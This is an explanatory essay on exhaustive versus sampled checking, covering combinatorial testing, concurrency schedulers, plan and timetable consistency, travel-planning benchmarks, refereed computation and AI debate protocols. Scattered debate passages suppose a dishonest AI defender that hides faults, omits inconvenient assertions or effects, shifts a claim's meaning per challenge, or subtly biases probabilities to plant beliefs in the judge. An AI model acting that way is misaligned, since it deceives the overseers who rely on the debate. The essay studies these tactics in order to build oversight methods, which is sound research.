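Doubling the number of settings, k, roughly quadruples the number of combinations. Each extra run covers, on average, a quarter of the combinations still missing, so about five extra runs make up for the doubling. Since each doubling of k adds about the same number of runs, the number needed grows with the logarithm of k.

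With the best arrays, doubling the number of on/off settings adds about one run. By Lawrence and colleagues' formula, 14 runs cover all pairs of 1,000 settings, and 24 runs cover all pairs of a million.

The number of runs grows much faster with the number of values per setting, v, and the strength, t, than with the number of settings, k. It is proportional to vᵗ log k, according to *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Covering all pairs of values for two settings with ten values each needs 100 runs. For 20 such settings, one tool covers all pairs in 180 runs, but covering all groups of four may take 20,000.

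A setting such as flow can have a huge number of values, so testers group them into classes and try one value from each. If a tester puts 2 and 3 litres per minute in the same class and tries only 3, they will miss the fault below 2.2 litres. Some settings are incompatible. A word processor can't make the same text both subscript and superscript, so a run with both settings turned on may not test its other combinations properly.

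### How many settings a failure involves

A strength-2 array is only guaranteed to trigger faults that depend on one or two settings. Six runs miss at least two of the eight combinations of any three on/off settings. To choose a strength, a tester needs to know how many conditions real failures depend on.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined 329 error reports from a large data management system under development at NASA. They compared the results with earlier studies of recalled medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. Bryce, Lei and colleagues (2010), in *Combinatorial Testing*, add data on network security software from 2006. The table gives the share of failures that depend on at most the stated number of conditions. The second column uses figures from Lawrence and colleagues to give the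 fewest runs for an array of that strength with ten on/off settings. A range means the exact minimum was unknown.

| Conditions, at most | Runs for ten settings | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 | 6 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 | 12 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 | 24 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
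| 5 | 48–56 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 96–116 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Testing all pairs would be almost enough for the medical devices, but could miss 38% of the network security failures. Results can also vary within one system. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo cite tests of the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, in which covering all pairs of inputs found over 80% of two types of planning bug but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

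Later work supports an upper limit of about six interacting variables. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports no failure involving more than six in thousands of failure reports. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that, in several studies, covering all groups of four to six settings found every fault that exhaustive testing found. This is stronger evidence than failure reports because exhaustive testing would also trigger faults that depend on more settings.

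Failure reports probably under-represent complicated faults. A fault that requires particular values for ten on/off settings occurs in one of 1,024 configurations, so few users will encounter it. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls had enough detail to classify, and simple failures may be easier to describe. The browser and server figures may instead overstate how many conditions faults require, because some reports listed conditions that might not have been necessary.

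Testing and ordinary use also remove the simple faults first, as SBA Research (2019) points out, so the faults left in a mature program should depend on more conditions. The table doesn't clearly show this pattern. One or two conditions were enough to trigger 97% of the failures in medical devices already on the market, compared with 93% in the NASA system, which was still under development.

All these figures describe accidental faults. In a debate, a defender that wrote the program could make a fault depend on 20 on/off settings. Random runs would then trigger it about once in a million, and an array of strength 6 would not be guaranteed to find it.

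### Faults that depend on the order of events

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warn that covering arrays may be less effective for software that depends on sequences of events. Many programs have several threads, or activities that run at the same time. Suppose one thread checks that a document exists and then prints it, while another deletes the document. The program crashes only if the deletion comes between the check and the printing. It could run correctly thousands of times with the same settings and inputs before it crashes.

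A scheduler decides which thread takes the next step. With two threads and 1,000 steps, there can be around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible schedules, which is too many to try. Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010) observe in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* that most of the order usually doesn't matter. They define the depth d of a bug as the smallest number of ordering constraints sufficient to trigger it. The printing bug has a depth of two because the check must come before the deletion, and the deletion before the printing.

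Choosing the next thread by flipping a coin at every step works badly even for some bugs of depth one. If one thread has to take 20 steps before the other takes its first, coin flips produce that order about once in a million runs. The scheduler that Burckhardt and colleagues propose, called PCT, makes far fewer random choices:

1. It gives the n threads random priorities and always runs the thread with the highest priority that isn't waiting for something.
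2. It picks d − 1 random change points among the k steps of the run. When the run reaches one, the current thread drops to a priority below all the starting ones.

For the printing bug to occur, the deleting thread must start with the lower priority, which has a probability of 1/2. The printing thread then runs first and checks the document. A change point must interrupt it between this check and printing, and in the worst case only one of the 1,000 steps is suitable. The deleting thread then deletes the document before the printing thread resumes. The chance of triggering the bug in each run is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/1,000 = 1/2,000.

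In general, one particular thread must start with the lowest priority and each change point must fall on the right step, so the chance is at least

1/(n × k^(d−1)).

If each run has a 1/2,000 chance of triggering the bug, the rule of three gives about 6,000 runs for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. At one second per run, that takes 100 minutes. A third constraint would require six million runs, or 69 days. PCT is therefore practical only for bugs of small depth, unless k is small. Burckhardt and colleagues reduce k by placing change points only at steps where threads can affect one another.

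They ran programs with known bugs a million times under each of several methods. The table gives the share of runs that triggered the bug in five of these programs, along with the minimum share guaranteed for PCT. Stress testing means running the program under heavy load, and random delays are pauses inserted where threads interact.

| | Threads | Depth | Stress testing | Random delays | PCT, guaranteed | PCT, measured |
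|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFT | 2 | 1 | 6% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| Barnes | 2 | 1 | 0.7% | 1.0% | 50% | 49% |
| Pbzip2 | 4 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 70% |
| Work-stealing queue | 2 | 2 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| Dryad | 5 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0.002% | 16% |

PCT often does much better than its guarantee because a program may offer many opportunities to trigger the same bug. If the printing thread takes 200 steps between the check and the printing, a change point at any of those steps is enough to trigger the bug. In Pbzip2, a file compression program, PCT also satisfies one of the two constraints automatically.

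The guaranteed figures for the last three programs use the full number of steps, k. For the work-stealing queue, a list of tasks that threads share, Burckhardt and colleagues reduced k from 1,488 to 75. With that value the formula gives a minimum of 0.7%, but the measured figure was 0.2%. The practical version of PCT may therefore not fully keep the theoretical guarantee. Unlike the theoretical algorithm, it sometimes lowers the priority of a thread that seems stuck, and Burckhardt and colleagues attribute the small shortfall in Barnes to this.

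PCT also found previously unknown bugs in Firefox and Internet Explorer, so it works on large programs. In *Randomized Testing of Distributed Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2018), Kulahcioglu Ozkan, Majumdar and colleagues seek the same kind of guarantee for systems that run on several computers.

PCT varies only the schedule, so the tester still has to choose the settings and inputs. A tester can combine the two methods to find a bug that needs both a particular pair of settings and a particular order of events. Running each of the six configurations 6,000 times with PCT takes 36,000 runs, or ten hours at one second per run.

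### A failing run has to reveal itself

Both methods are useful only if someone or something notices the failure. A crash is the easiest sign to notice, but many faulty programs don't crash. Bryce and colleagues give the example of an online bookshop whose software keeps running but produces wrong results, which could ruin the business.

Programmers can add assertions, which are checks that stop the program when something that should always be true is false. Suppose a sensor reports an indoor temperature of 20 °C, and another function treats it as 20 °F, about −7 °C. The program keeps running without reporting an error. An assertion that the indoor temperature is above freezing would expose the fault, but only if someone had written it. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei cite tests of smart cards in which assertions combined with covering arrays found 80% to 90% of the errors.

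If a failure is visible only half the time, PCT needs twice as many runs. More runs don't help if no check can detect the failure. A covering array is more vulnerable to an occasional silent failure, because some combinations occur only once. In the table of six runs, run 4 is the only one with both A and J on, so if it fails unnoticed, the tester misses the fault.

In a debate, a defender could leave out the assertions that its program would fail, and thousands of clean runs would then be little evidence that the program is correct. If the challenger writes the assertions, the judge has to decide whether a failed assertion reflects a real requirement. Assertions about current behaviour would not expose a design that works now but is hard to extend, such as the search tool in which every function assumes Python.

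Stories have no equivalent of a crash. Someone who reads a whole novel encounters every pair of chapters, but has to notice unaided that chapter 20 contradicts chapter 2. Most plans have the same problem until someone carries them out. But if a plan states exactly what each step requires and changes, a program can simulate the steps in order and stop at the first one whose requirements aren't met.

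## Plans whose steps interfere: checking every interaction

Simulating a plan tests only one order of its steps. Many plans leave the order partly open, often because different people carry out the steps, and ten steps with no fixed order can happen in 3,628,800 different orders. If the plan records what each step needs and which step supplies it, a reviewer can cover every order at once by looking for steps that could undo something another step relies on.

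### A step that undoes another

Suppose an office wants to move its customer records to a new system. At the end, the new system should contain the records and the spare drive should be empty. The plan has four steps:

- A: copy the old records from the server to the spare drive
- B: install the new system, which erases the server
- C: load the records from the drive into the new system
- D: wipe the drive

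Each step is sensible on its own. C needs both the copy and the new system, so it has to come after A and B, which leaves eight possible orders. Only one of them works. Six lose the records, and one leaves a copy on the drive.

Planners describe such dependencies with *causal links*. A causal link records that a producer p supplies a condition Q that a consumer c needs. Another step t *threatens* the link if

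t deletes Q, and O ∪ {p < t < c} is consistent,

where O is the set of ordering constraints in the plan. In other words, t undoes Q, and nothing in the plan prevents t from happening between p and c. *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning* (2026) still uses this definition, which dates back to at least the 1990s.

The office's plan has five links, if we treat the starting situation as a producer and the goal as a consumer:

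| Producer | Condition | Consumer | Threat | Possible fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Old records on the server | A | B erases them | B after A |
| A | Copy on the drive | C | D wipes it | D before A, or D after C |
| B | New system installed | C | – | – |
| C | Records in the new system | Goal | – | – |
| D | Empty drive | Goal | A fills it | A before D |

B would also erase the records in the new system, but it has to come before C, so it can't threaten the fourth link. The last row rules out putting D before A, so D has to come after C. The only order left is A, B, C, D.

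A planner can remove a threat by moving the threatening step before the producer or after the consumer, unless other constraints forbid both. Researchers call these fixes promotion and demotion, but disagree on which is which.

A plan is valid if each condition that a step needs has a causal link supporting it and no step threatens a link. The steps will then work in any order the constraints allow. The first requirement also catches some missing steps. If a conference plan includes sending out the venue's address but not booking a venue, no link supports the condition "venue booked". A reviewer can see this gap in the list of links without searching the whole plan.

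### Counting the checks

The witness to a threat is usually three steps: the producer, the consumer and the step that comes between them. A plan with 40 steps has 9,880 groups of three, but a reviewer who has the causal links can ignore most of them. With 60 links, comparing every step with every link takes at most 40 × 60 = 2,400 checks. The reviewer can also skip each link's own producer and consumer, which leaves 2,280 checks if both are always among the 40 steps.

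A person who spends a minute on each check needs 40 hours to do 2,400 of them. A program that has a list of each step's effects can do them all in a fraction of a second. Sampling would be a poor substitute for checking every interaction, because it could easily miss a single threat that ruins the plan.

Small changes to the plan take little work to check. A new step must be compared with the 60 existing links, and each link it adds must be compared with the other steps.

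Checking one step against one link is enough only if conditions and effects are simple facts. Suppose a delivery needs at least one of a building's two lifts. One step shuts the first lift for repairs and another shuts the second. Neither step alone makes the delivery impossible, but together they do. *Goal Regression*, a paper on the logic of planning, argues that threats need a more general definition when goals and effects can take more complex logical forms. Comparing every pair of steps with every link in the 40-step plan would take up to 46,800 checks, which is still easy for a program, but larger combinations of steps quickly become too numerous to check.

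### Time constraints that form a cycle

A plan can also fail because its steps don't fit into the available time. Suppose B must happen at least 3 hours after A, C at least 4 hours after B, and C at most 6 hours after A. Any two of these constraints are compatible, but all three are not, because the first two mean that C can't happen until 7 hours after A.

Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, call a set of such constraints a simple temporal problem. To check it, we write each constraint as an upper limit on the difference between two times:

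- A − B ≤ −3
- B − C ≤ −4
- C − A ≤ 6

Adding the three lines gives 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible.

The same calculation can be done on a graph. Each constraint of the form Y − X ≤ w becomes an arrow from X to Y with length w. The example has an arrow of length 6 from A to C, one of length −4 from C to B, and one of length −3 from B to A. These arrows form a loop with a total length of −1, which makes it a *negative cycle*.

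A set of these constraints is consistent if and only if its graph has no negative cycle. Dechter and colleagues credit this theorem to several earlier papers. A conflict between two constraints, such as "at least 3 hours after A" and "at most 2 hours after A", is a negative cycle with two arrows.

The proof also shows how to construct a timetable. If the graph has no negative cycle, each step's time can be the length of the shortest route to it from the starting point. The shortest route to Y can't be longer than the shortest route to X plus the length of the arrow from X to Y, so every constraint holds. If we relax the 6-hour limit to 8 hours and start A at time 0, the shortest routes put C at 8 and B at 8 − 4 = 4. These times satisfy all three constraints.

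As with imports, a program can check the whole graph instead of sampling paths. A standard method takes about n³ operations for n time points. A plan with 40 steps has 80 time points if we count the start and end of each step, so the check takes about 512,000 operations. *Models and algorithms for simple disjunctive temporal problems* (2023) tested several methods on networks with up to 25,600 time points. Some of these networks contained a single negative cycle that ran through every point. The fastest method began with Bellman–Ford, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths.

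A judge in a debate could ask the defender for a timetable instead of looking for cycles. If the constraints contain a negative cycle, every timetable violates at least one constraint, and the judge can see the violation by comparing that constraint with the times of its two steps. The timetable serves the same purpose as numbering the sub-claims in a possibly circular argument.

### When a constraint offers alternatives

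The check becomes much harder when constraints contain an "or". In an example from Dechter and colleagues, John gets to work either by car, which takes 30–40 minutes, or by bus, which takes at least 60. Fred either drives, which takes 20–30 minutes, or uses a carpool, which takes 40–50. John leaves home between 7:10 and 7:20, Fred arrives at work between 8:00 and 8:10, and John arrives 10–20 minutes after Fred leaves home. Three of the four combinations of transport are possible. The fourth, in which John takes the bus and Fred uses the carpool, is impossible. Fred has to leave by 7:30, so John must arrive by 7:50, but the bus can't get him there before 8:10.

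Each combination is a simple temporal problem, so a program could check them one at a time, but 60 two-way choices produce about 10¹⁸ combinations. The general problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Still, programs can often rule out many combinations early, when the first few choices already form a negative cycle.

Checking only small groups of steps can miss a conflict in the whole plan. Suppose one person has to attend four one-hour meetings but has only three one-hour slots free. Any three meetings fit, so a reviewer who checked every group of three would find nothing wrong. Dechter and colleagues use a mathematically equivalent example to show that a method based on groups of three can miss an inconsistency.

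### Why a budget is different

A budget overrun also involves the whole plan, but the total cost is a sum, so the additive model applies. Suppose a plan has 400 purchases and a budget of $90,000. In a random sample of 50 purchases, the average price is $260, with a standard deviation of $100. The estimated total is $104,000, with a 95% margin of error of about $10,400, so the plan is very probably over budget. If the budget were $100,000, the same sample would not settle whether the plan is over budget, and the reviewer would have to check more prices.

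*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes a program that tracks a trip's budget as a running total. After one flight booking, the program reports that the traveller has spent $474 of $1,700 and has $1,226 left. To check the next purchase against the budget, it needs only the amount left, not a record of earlier purchases. But whether it is safe to wipe a drive depends on which other steps have already happened.

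A property is *global* if it depends on the whole plan. It is relational, in the sense that makes sampling difficult, if it depends on how particular steps combine and not just on a sum of values that each step has on its own. A flaw can have either property without the other:

| | Single steps or a sum | Particular steps in combination |
|---|---|---|
| A small part of the plan | A hotel that doesn't allow the traveller's dog | Wiping the drive before loading the records |
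| The whole plan | A budget overrun | A negative cycle through every step |

A plan's total cost is not always the sum of what each step would cost alone. If two tickets are cheaper when bought together, the price of each depends on whether the plan includes the other. A reviewer can often still add up the costs by treating the two tickets as one purchase.

### Meeting most constraints and meeting them all

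*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could plan trips of three to seven days. The benchmark has 1,225 requests, each with at least one workable plan. A plan has to satisfy up to eight commonsense constraints, such as not repeating a restaurant, and the user's own requirements, such as a budget or room type.

The researchers report the share of individual constraints that the plans met (the micro pass rate) and the share of plans that met every constraint of a given kind (the macro pass rate). GPT-4-Turbo had these results on 1,000 requests when it received all the necessary travel information:

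| | Constraints met | Plans that met them all |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense constraints | 80.6% | 15.2% |
| User's requirements | 44.3% | 23.1% |
| Both kinds together | – | 4.4% |

When GPT-4-Turbo also had to find the information itself, only 0.6% of its plans met every constraint.

The gap between the two columns gives little reason to think that satisfying one constraint made another harder to satisfy, though Xie and colleagues take it as evidence that models fail to consider constraints together. A large gap would appear even if the constraints were unrelated. If a plan had an 80.6% chance of meeting each of eight constraints independently, its chance of meeting all eight would be 0.806⁸, or about 18%. Using the separate pass rate for each constraint gives about 12%. The actual figure, 15.2%, is between the two.

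Judging by the results for individual constraints, relational ones weren't always harder either. Avoiding repeated attractions requires comparing different days, and GPT-4-Turbo always managed it. It also avoided repeated restaurants in about 90% of plans, but respected hotels' minimum stays in only 29% to 37%, depending on the difficulty of the request. Xie and colleagues call the minimum stay a global constraint, like the budget, although a reviewer can check it from a single hotel stay.

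Only 25% to 37% of GPT-4-Turbo's plans stayed within budget. Checking the total is easy, but a planner choosing the first day's flight has to leave enough money for later hotels and meals.

### Planning benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because by the end of 2025 systems that checked and repaired their plans could solve most of TravelPlanner. *TriFlow* (2025) describes a system that used GPT-4o, with up to eight rounds of refinement, and met every constraint in 91.1% of 180 test requests. GPT-4-Turbo had met them all in 4.4% of the same requests, even with all the information supplied. The newer model may account for part of the difference.

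Newer benchmarks are harder. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 533 solvable travel requests and 267 impossible ones, using an invented but consistent database of flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars. A program scored each plan by fixed rules. GPT-5.6 did best, producing a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the solvable requests. The median model did so for 6.6%, and the worst for none. The researchers could not test Claude models because they were unavailable where the experiment was run.

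GPT-5.6 met travellers' unstated needs on only 46.3% of the tasks where that check applied. It passed every other type of check on at least 86.7% of the tasks where each applied, so its failures don't come mainly from many small risks adding up. For example, a request might mention an elderly traveller without listing the facilities that person would need. A hotel that lacks them is a separable defect, because a reviewer who knows the traveller's needs can see it in the hotel's entry. The scoring program uses a fixed list of facilities for each type of traveller, so some plans may fail for lacking something a real traveller wouldn't miss.

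Travel time between stops is a relational constraint. A museum visit that ends at 2:00 and a castle tour that starts at 2:15 may each be fine alone, but the plan fails if the castle is an hour away. GPT-5.6 made this kind of mistake in 13.3% of the relevant tasks and the weakest model in 93.8%, although every model could use a tool with the same travel times as the scoring program. Checking a finished itinerary for these mistakes takes little work because only consecutive stops on the same day matter. A seven-day trip with five stops a day has 28 gaps to check.

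*GroupTravelBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in plans for groups. Among the errors that made plans invalid, missing transport between activities in the same city was about ten times as common as any other type.

Models can be much better at judging whether a trip is possible than at planning one. In Qi and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 refused 97.0% of the impossible requests and gave the right reason. In *LiveGeo* (2026), two Gemini models judged feasibility consistently 97.1% of the time but passed only about 19% to 21% of the tests on most measures of the route. More elaborate prompts may not help much. *TravelEval* (2026) reports only marginal gains from them, and no model or prompting strategy did well on every measure.

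### When nobody can check everything

These exhaustive checks all need a complete list of what each step requires and changes. Most plans are in prose, so a person or program has to write that list first. If the list omits a tenth of the effects, about a tenth of the threats will go unnoticed, even if all 2,400 checks are correct. TravelPlanner's scoring also needs a language model to turn each written plan into structured data before it applies fixed rules. In a debate, a defender that supplies the list could leave out an inconvenient effect.

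A reviewer could instead compare the written steps directly with the links, but a plan with 400 steps and 600 links would need up to 240,000 comparisons, or 4,000 hours at a minute each. For a plan that size, anchored search from random links is useful again. If 5% of the links have a threat, a random sample of 59 links has a 95% chance of including at least one threatened link. Checking those 59 against every step still takes up to 23,600 comparisons, and would probably miss the threat if the plan had only one.

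Some side effects are unknown to everyone involved. Installing the office's new system might disable the port that the spare drive uses, so nobody can load the records. If no description of the installation mentions this, neither reading every step nor comparing every pair of steps will reveal it. A rehearsal on a spare server might reveal it, just as running a program can expose a fault its reviewers missed.

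Other people can also interfere with a plan. A colleague might borrow the spare drive and overwrite the copy, but the basic definition of a threat covers only changes made by the plan's own steps. *Partial-Order Planning with Concurrent Interacting Actions* (2011) extends the definition to simultaneous actions, so a step can threaten a link even if it happens at the same time as the producer. This helps when several people share a plan, but the reviewer still has to know what each of them will do.

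The timetable check has a similar limit, because it shows only that some set of times works. Suppose a supplier delivers a machine 2 to 5 days after the order, and the installers, who need the machine, come exactly 3 days after the order. A delivery on day 2 satisfies all these constraints, so they contain no negative cycle. But the supplier chooses the day, and the plan fails if the machine arrives on day 5. The reviewer therefore also has to ask who controls each time.

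## Disputed computations: finding the one wrong step

A plan is hard to check when nobody knows everything that each step changes. But when a computer program runs without outside input, everything that can affect its later steps is in the computer's memory and registers (small stores inside the processor). Their contents at a given moment are the program's *state*. If two computers run the same program and report different results, a referee can use their records of the state to find one step that shows which computer is wrong.

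Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed this method in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) for a client whose computer is too weak to run the program. The client pays several servers to run it and gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. If the servers all agree, the client accepts their answer at once, as the blockchain paper *Specular* (2022) explains, and it uses the method only when they disagree.

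### Halving a million steps

Suppose two servers run the same million-step program from the same state but end in different states. A referee asks both for their state after step 500,000. If the two states match, an error occurred in the second half, and if they differ, one occurred in the first. The referee then asks about the middle of that half, and so on. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, at most 20 rounds narrow the dispute to a single step.

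For example, the servers might agree on the state after step 613,206 and disagree on the state after step 613,207. If that step adds the numbers in two memory cells, and the servers agree that the cells contain 20 and 22, the referee only has to do the addition. By contrast, a small random sample of steps would almost certainly miss a single wrong one.

This step may not be the first at which the servers diverged, because their states can differ, match again and differ later. But the servers agree on the state before this step and disagree on the state after it, so at least one of them must have carried it out incorrectly.

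A state can be far too large to send 20 times, so the servers send a *hash*, a short code calculated from the whole state. Finding two states with the same hash is practically impossible, so the hash also commits a server to its claim, and the server can't invent a different state after seeing where the search leads.

To check the last step, the referee needs only the memory cells that the step reads or changes. Servers can combine hashes in a tree, so that a short chain of them proves what one cell contains. For a memory with a billion cells, the chain has about 30 hashes. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), the referee's work therefore grows only with the logarithms of the number of steps and the memory size. A dishonest server might also try to stall, so in *Dave* (2024), a version designed for open networks, a party that runs out of time loses the match.

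### Disputes about training a neural network

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to machine learning, where customers often pay outside companies to train a model. The state consists of the model's parameters and some running figures that the training algorithm keeps. For a model with eight billion parameters, hashing the state took about 15 seconds, so hashing it after each of a million training steps would take almost six months.

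Verde's servers instead save the state at a limited number of checkpoints, for example 100. In a dispute, the referee compares the two servers' lists of checkpoint hashes and finds the first checkpoint where they differ. The servers then repeat only the hundredth of the training just before that checkpoint, saving 100 new checkpoints. Three rounds are enough for a million steps, since 100³ is a million. The repeated training adds only about 1% to the original work. Verde sends all the hashes at once rather than searching by halves because this is more efficient when there are so few.

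Even one training step is too much work for a weak referee. Each step consists of many operations, such as multiplying two matrices, so the servers also hash the inputs and outputs of each operation. The referee finds the first operation where these records differ. If the servers disagree about which operation comes next or what its inputs are, the referee can settle this from the model's design and the earlier hashes. The referee has to carry out the operation only if they disagree about its output, and this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

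All of this assumes that honest servers get exactly the same numbers, which isn't always true. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Different processors may add in different orders, and the referee would then find a dispute between two honest servers.

Arun and colleagues wrote a library that fixes the order. On one type of processor, it made training a one-billion-parameter Llama model take 67% longer, and training the smaller DistilBERT more than four times as long. A cryptographic proof that a server ran the program correctly would add far more computation. They estimate that it takes at least 10,000 times as much as running the program. The library handled only training on a single graphics processor, whereas large models need many.

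The method also fails if every server is dishonest. If they all report the same wrong answer, no dispute begins, and if they report different wrong answers, the referee still accepts one of them.

### One debater writes the record and the other names a mistake

Two honest experts who summarise the same chapter will hardly ever write exactly the same words, so comparing their records would produce disputes everywhere. In a debate, only the defender has to write a record, and the challenger points to a mistake in it.

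In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove that the judge of a disputed computation has to read only a small part of it. A step in the computation can be a question for a person, such as whether a medical study has a clear methodological flaw. Their motivating example is a long contract written by a language model, in which a single misplaced comma can cost millions.

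One protocol finds the wrong step by repeatedly halving the disputed part of the computation. In each round, the defender says what the middle state should be, and the challenger chooses which half to dispute. The judge has to read a complete state every round, which is a lot of work if the states are large.

With *cross-examination*, the defender instead writes the whole transcript of the computation. The challenger names one step and the earlier entries it depends on, and the judge reads those entries and checks only that step. This works because if a computation starts correctly but reaches a wrong answer, at least one step doesn't follow from the entries it uses.

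The table gives the resource requirements that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove, ignoring constant factors. T is the number of steps, S is the size of the state, and l is the length of a question to a person.

| | Search by halves | Cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Work for each honest debater | T log T | T log T |
| Work for the judge | S log T | l log T |
| Questions to a person | fixed number | fixed number |

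Only the judge saves work. To be sure of finding a mistake, an honest challenger has to repeat the whole computation.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits the judge has to read when the computation is a circuit of two-input logic gates. The defender writes down the output of every gate, and the challenger names one that is wrong. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, the judge can settle the dispute by reading 23 bits: 20 to identify the gate, one for its output and two for its inputs.

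### Questioning separate copies of a debater

Cross-examination can also mean questioning several copies of the same debater. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues introduced the idea in *Writeup*, a summary of research at OpenAI in 2019. It helps against a debater who changes the meaning of a claim depending on the challenge.

Suppose a warehouse will receive 20 chairs before Friday, 10 on Friday and 10 afterwards. A dishonest defender claims that 50 chairs will arrive, 30 in the first part of the period and 20 in the second. The defender then counts Friday in whichever part the challenger disputes, so the disputed number is always correct, although the true total is 40.

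The challenger can prevent this by first asking a separate copy of the defender which part includes Friday. The copy isn't told which number the challenger will dispute, so it can't choose the convenient answer. If it chooses the first part, the second number is wrong, and vice versa. With a language model, creating such a copy only requires running the model again without the earlier messages. A full transcript also removes much of this freedom, because the defender has to write every entry before the challenger chooses one.

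Separate copies are also useful when people would answer the same question differently. In a protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the defender states at each step the probability that a person would say yes, and the debaters draw the answer at random with that probability. Each gets part of the random number from a copy of the other, so neither can control the draw. If the challenger objects to a probability, the judge compares it with the answers of real people. In one example, the defender excludes a study on caffeine and puts the probability that a person would call it flawed at 3/4. The defender wins if about three quarters of the people asked call it flawed.

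The number of answers needed doesn't depend on the length of the computation. It grows with K², where K measures how strongly errors in the individual probabilities can affect the final result. But the published formula is

192 × (150K)² × ln 100,

which is about 20 million answers to one question even when K is 1. The proof uses convenient numbers, and a version checked by computer uses different ones, so a real debate might need far fewer. The theorem explains how the cost grows, but it is no guide to how many people a judge would have to ask.

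### What a correct verdict leaves open

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater can usually win with many different true arguments. Someone who argues that a bridge is unsafe could choose evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, although the debate isn't about who is to blame. The verdict may be correct, but the judge comes away with a belief the debater wanted to plant.

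The analysis covers the protocol with random answers. The defender shifts every stated probability slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact. A shift smaller than 1/(2,400K) hardly affects the defender's chance of winning. The information the transcript reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the shift, up to a limit.

For K = 1, the largest shift covered by this result is about 0.04 percentage points. At that size, the number of steps times the square of the shift reaches 1 only after almost six million steps. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests the proven leak is small in short debates. Choosing among arguments in ordinary language probably gives a debater much more freedom.

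Holland and colleagues propose letting the challenger also object to the average error over a series of recent steps. Averaging over 100 steps can reveal a consistent shift about a tenth as large as one detectable from a single step, but the judge must then check 100 steps instead of one. The proposal limits only the kind of leak they studied. It wouldn't stop a challenger who knows of ten real flaws in a codebase from always naming the one that embarrasses a competitor.

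### A ledger for a story

These protocols work because a record of the state turns a conflict between distant steps into one step that doesn't follow from the record. The theorems are about computations, so applying them to a novel is speculative, but the three sentences about Ana, Ben and Cleo suggest how it could work. If the defender has to write down the order of departure after each sentence, the record after two sentences is "Ana, Ben, Cleo". The third sentence, in which Cleo leaves before Ana, contradicts that record, so the judge only has to check the third sentence against it.

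For a novel, the defender could keep a ledger of where each character is and what they know after every chapter. Suppose Ines goes to prison in chapter 5 and attends a dinner in chapter 31, and no chapter mentions her release. Without a ledger, the judge would have to read everything in between to be sure her release is never mentioned.

With a ledger, the defender can list Ines as in prison after chapter 30, which conflicts with chapter 31, or record her release earlier, for example after chapter 17. If the defender records the earlier release, the challenger names chapter 17, and the judge sees that it contains no release. In either case, the judge reads one chapter and the ledger entries for Ines before and after it. If the novel has 40 chapters of equal length, that is about 2.5% of the text.

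The same ledger would show the problem with Kane's dying words. After his death scene, it lists no one who knows them, so a later scene in which reporters discuss them doesn't follow from the record.

The ledger has to follow the order of events, which may differ from the order of the chapters. It also has to separate what happened from what a character claims, or a narrator's lie would look like a mistake.

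### Contracts for a codebase

An interface contract specifies what a function needs and what it provides. Suppose one function's contract specifies that it returns a temperature in Celsius, and a second function calls it but treats the result as Fahrenheit. The second function is wrong because it contradicts the unit in the contract. The judge can see this without reading the first function's code.

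The same reasoning could apply to a whole program. The defender claims that every function fulfils its contract as long as the functions it calls fulfil theirs. If the program's own contract specifies the right result and the program finishes with a wrong one, at least one function must have broken its contract. The challenger names that function, and the judge reads its code and the contracts of the functions it calls. If it calls six others, the judge reads one function and six short contracts, however large the codebase is.

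### Facts missing from the record

A computer's state contains everything that later steps can use, whereas a story's ledger contains only the facts that someone chose to include. In the story where a late October afternoon turns into a spring morning, a ledger of places and knowledge would have no entry for the season, so every step would seem correct. Wan and Chen's writing system keeps a structured record of each story, but its stories still contain contradictions.

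Contracts have the same weakness. If neither contract specifies a date format, two modules that disagree about it can both fulfil their contracts.

Recording every fact would make the ledger about as long as the novel. Instead, the judge could let the challenger choose more facts to track. If the challenger asks for the season, the defender has to record it after every chapter, and one of these entries will be wrong or will conflict with the next chapter. But the challenger still has to notice that the season matters. Once it has, showing the judge the two conflicting passages may be simpler, as in a debate without an agreed computation.

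Even a complete record wouldn't help a challenger show that a design is poor, because every step in a poor design can be correct. If every function in a hub fulfils its contract, a challenger who thinks the hub has too many dependencies has no incorrect entry to name. Every function in the search tool can also fulfil its contract, even though they all assume Python.

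## AI debate: a challenger names the conflicting pair

Even without a ledger, a challenger can name two conflicting passages for the judge to read. These passages are a *nominated pair*, as opposed to a pair drawn at random.

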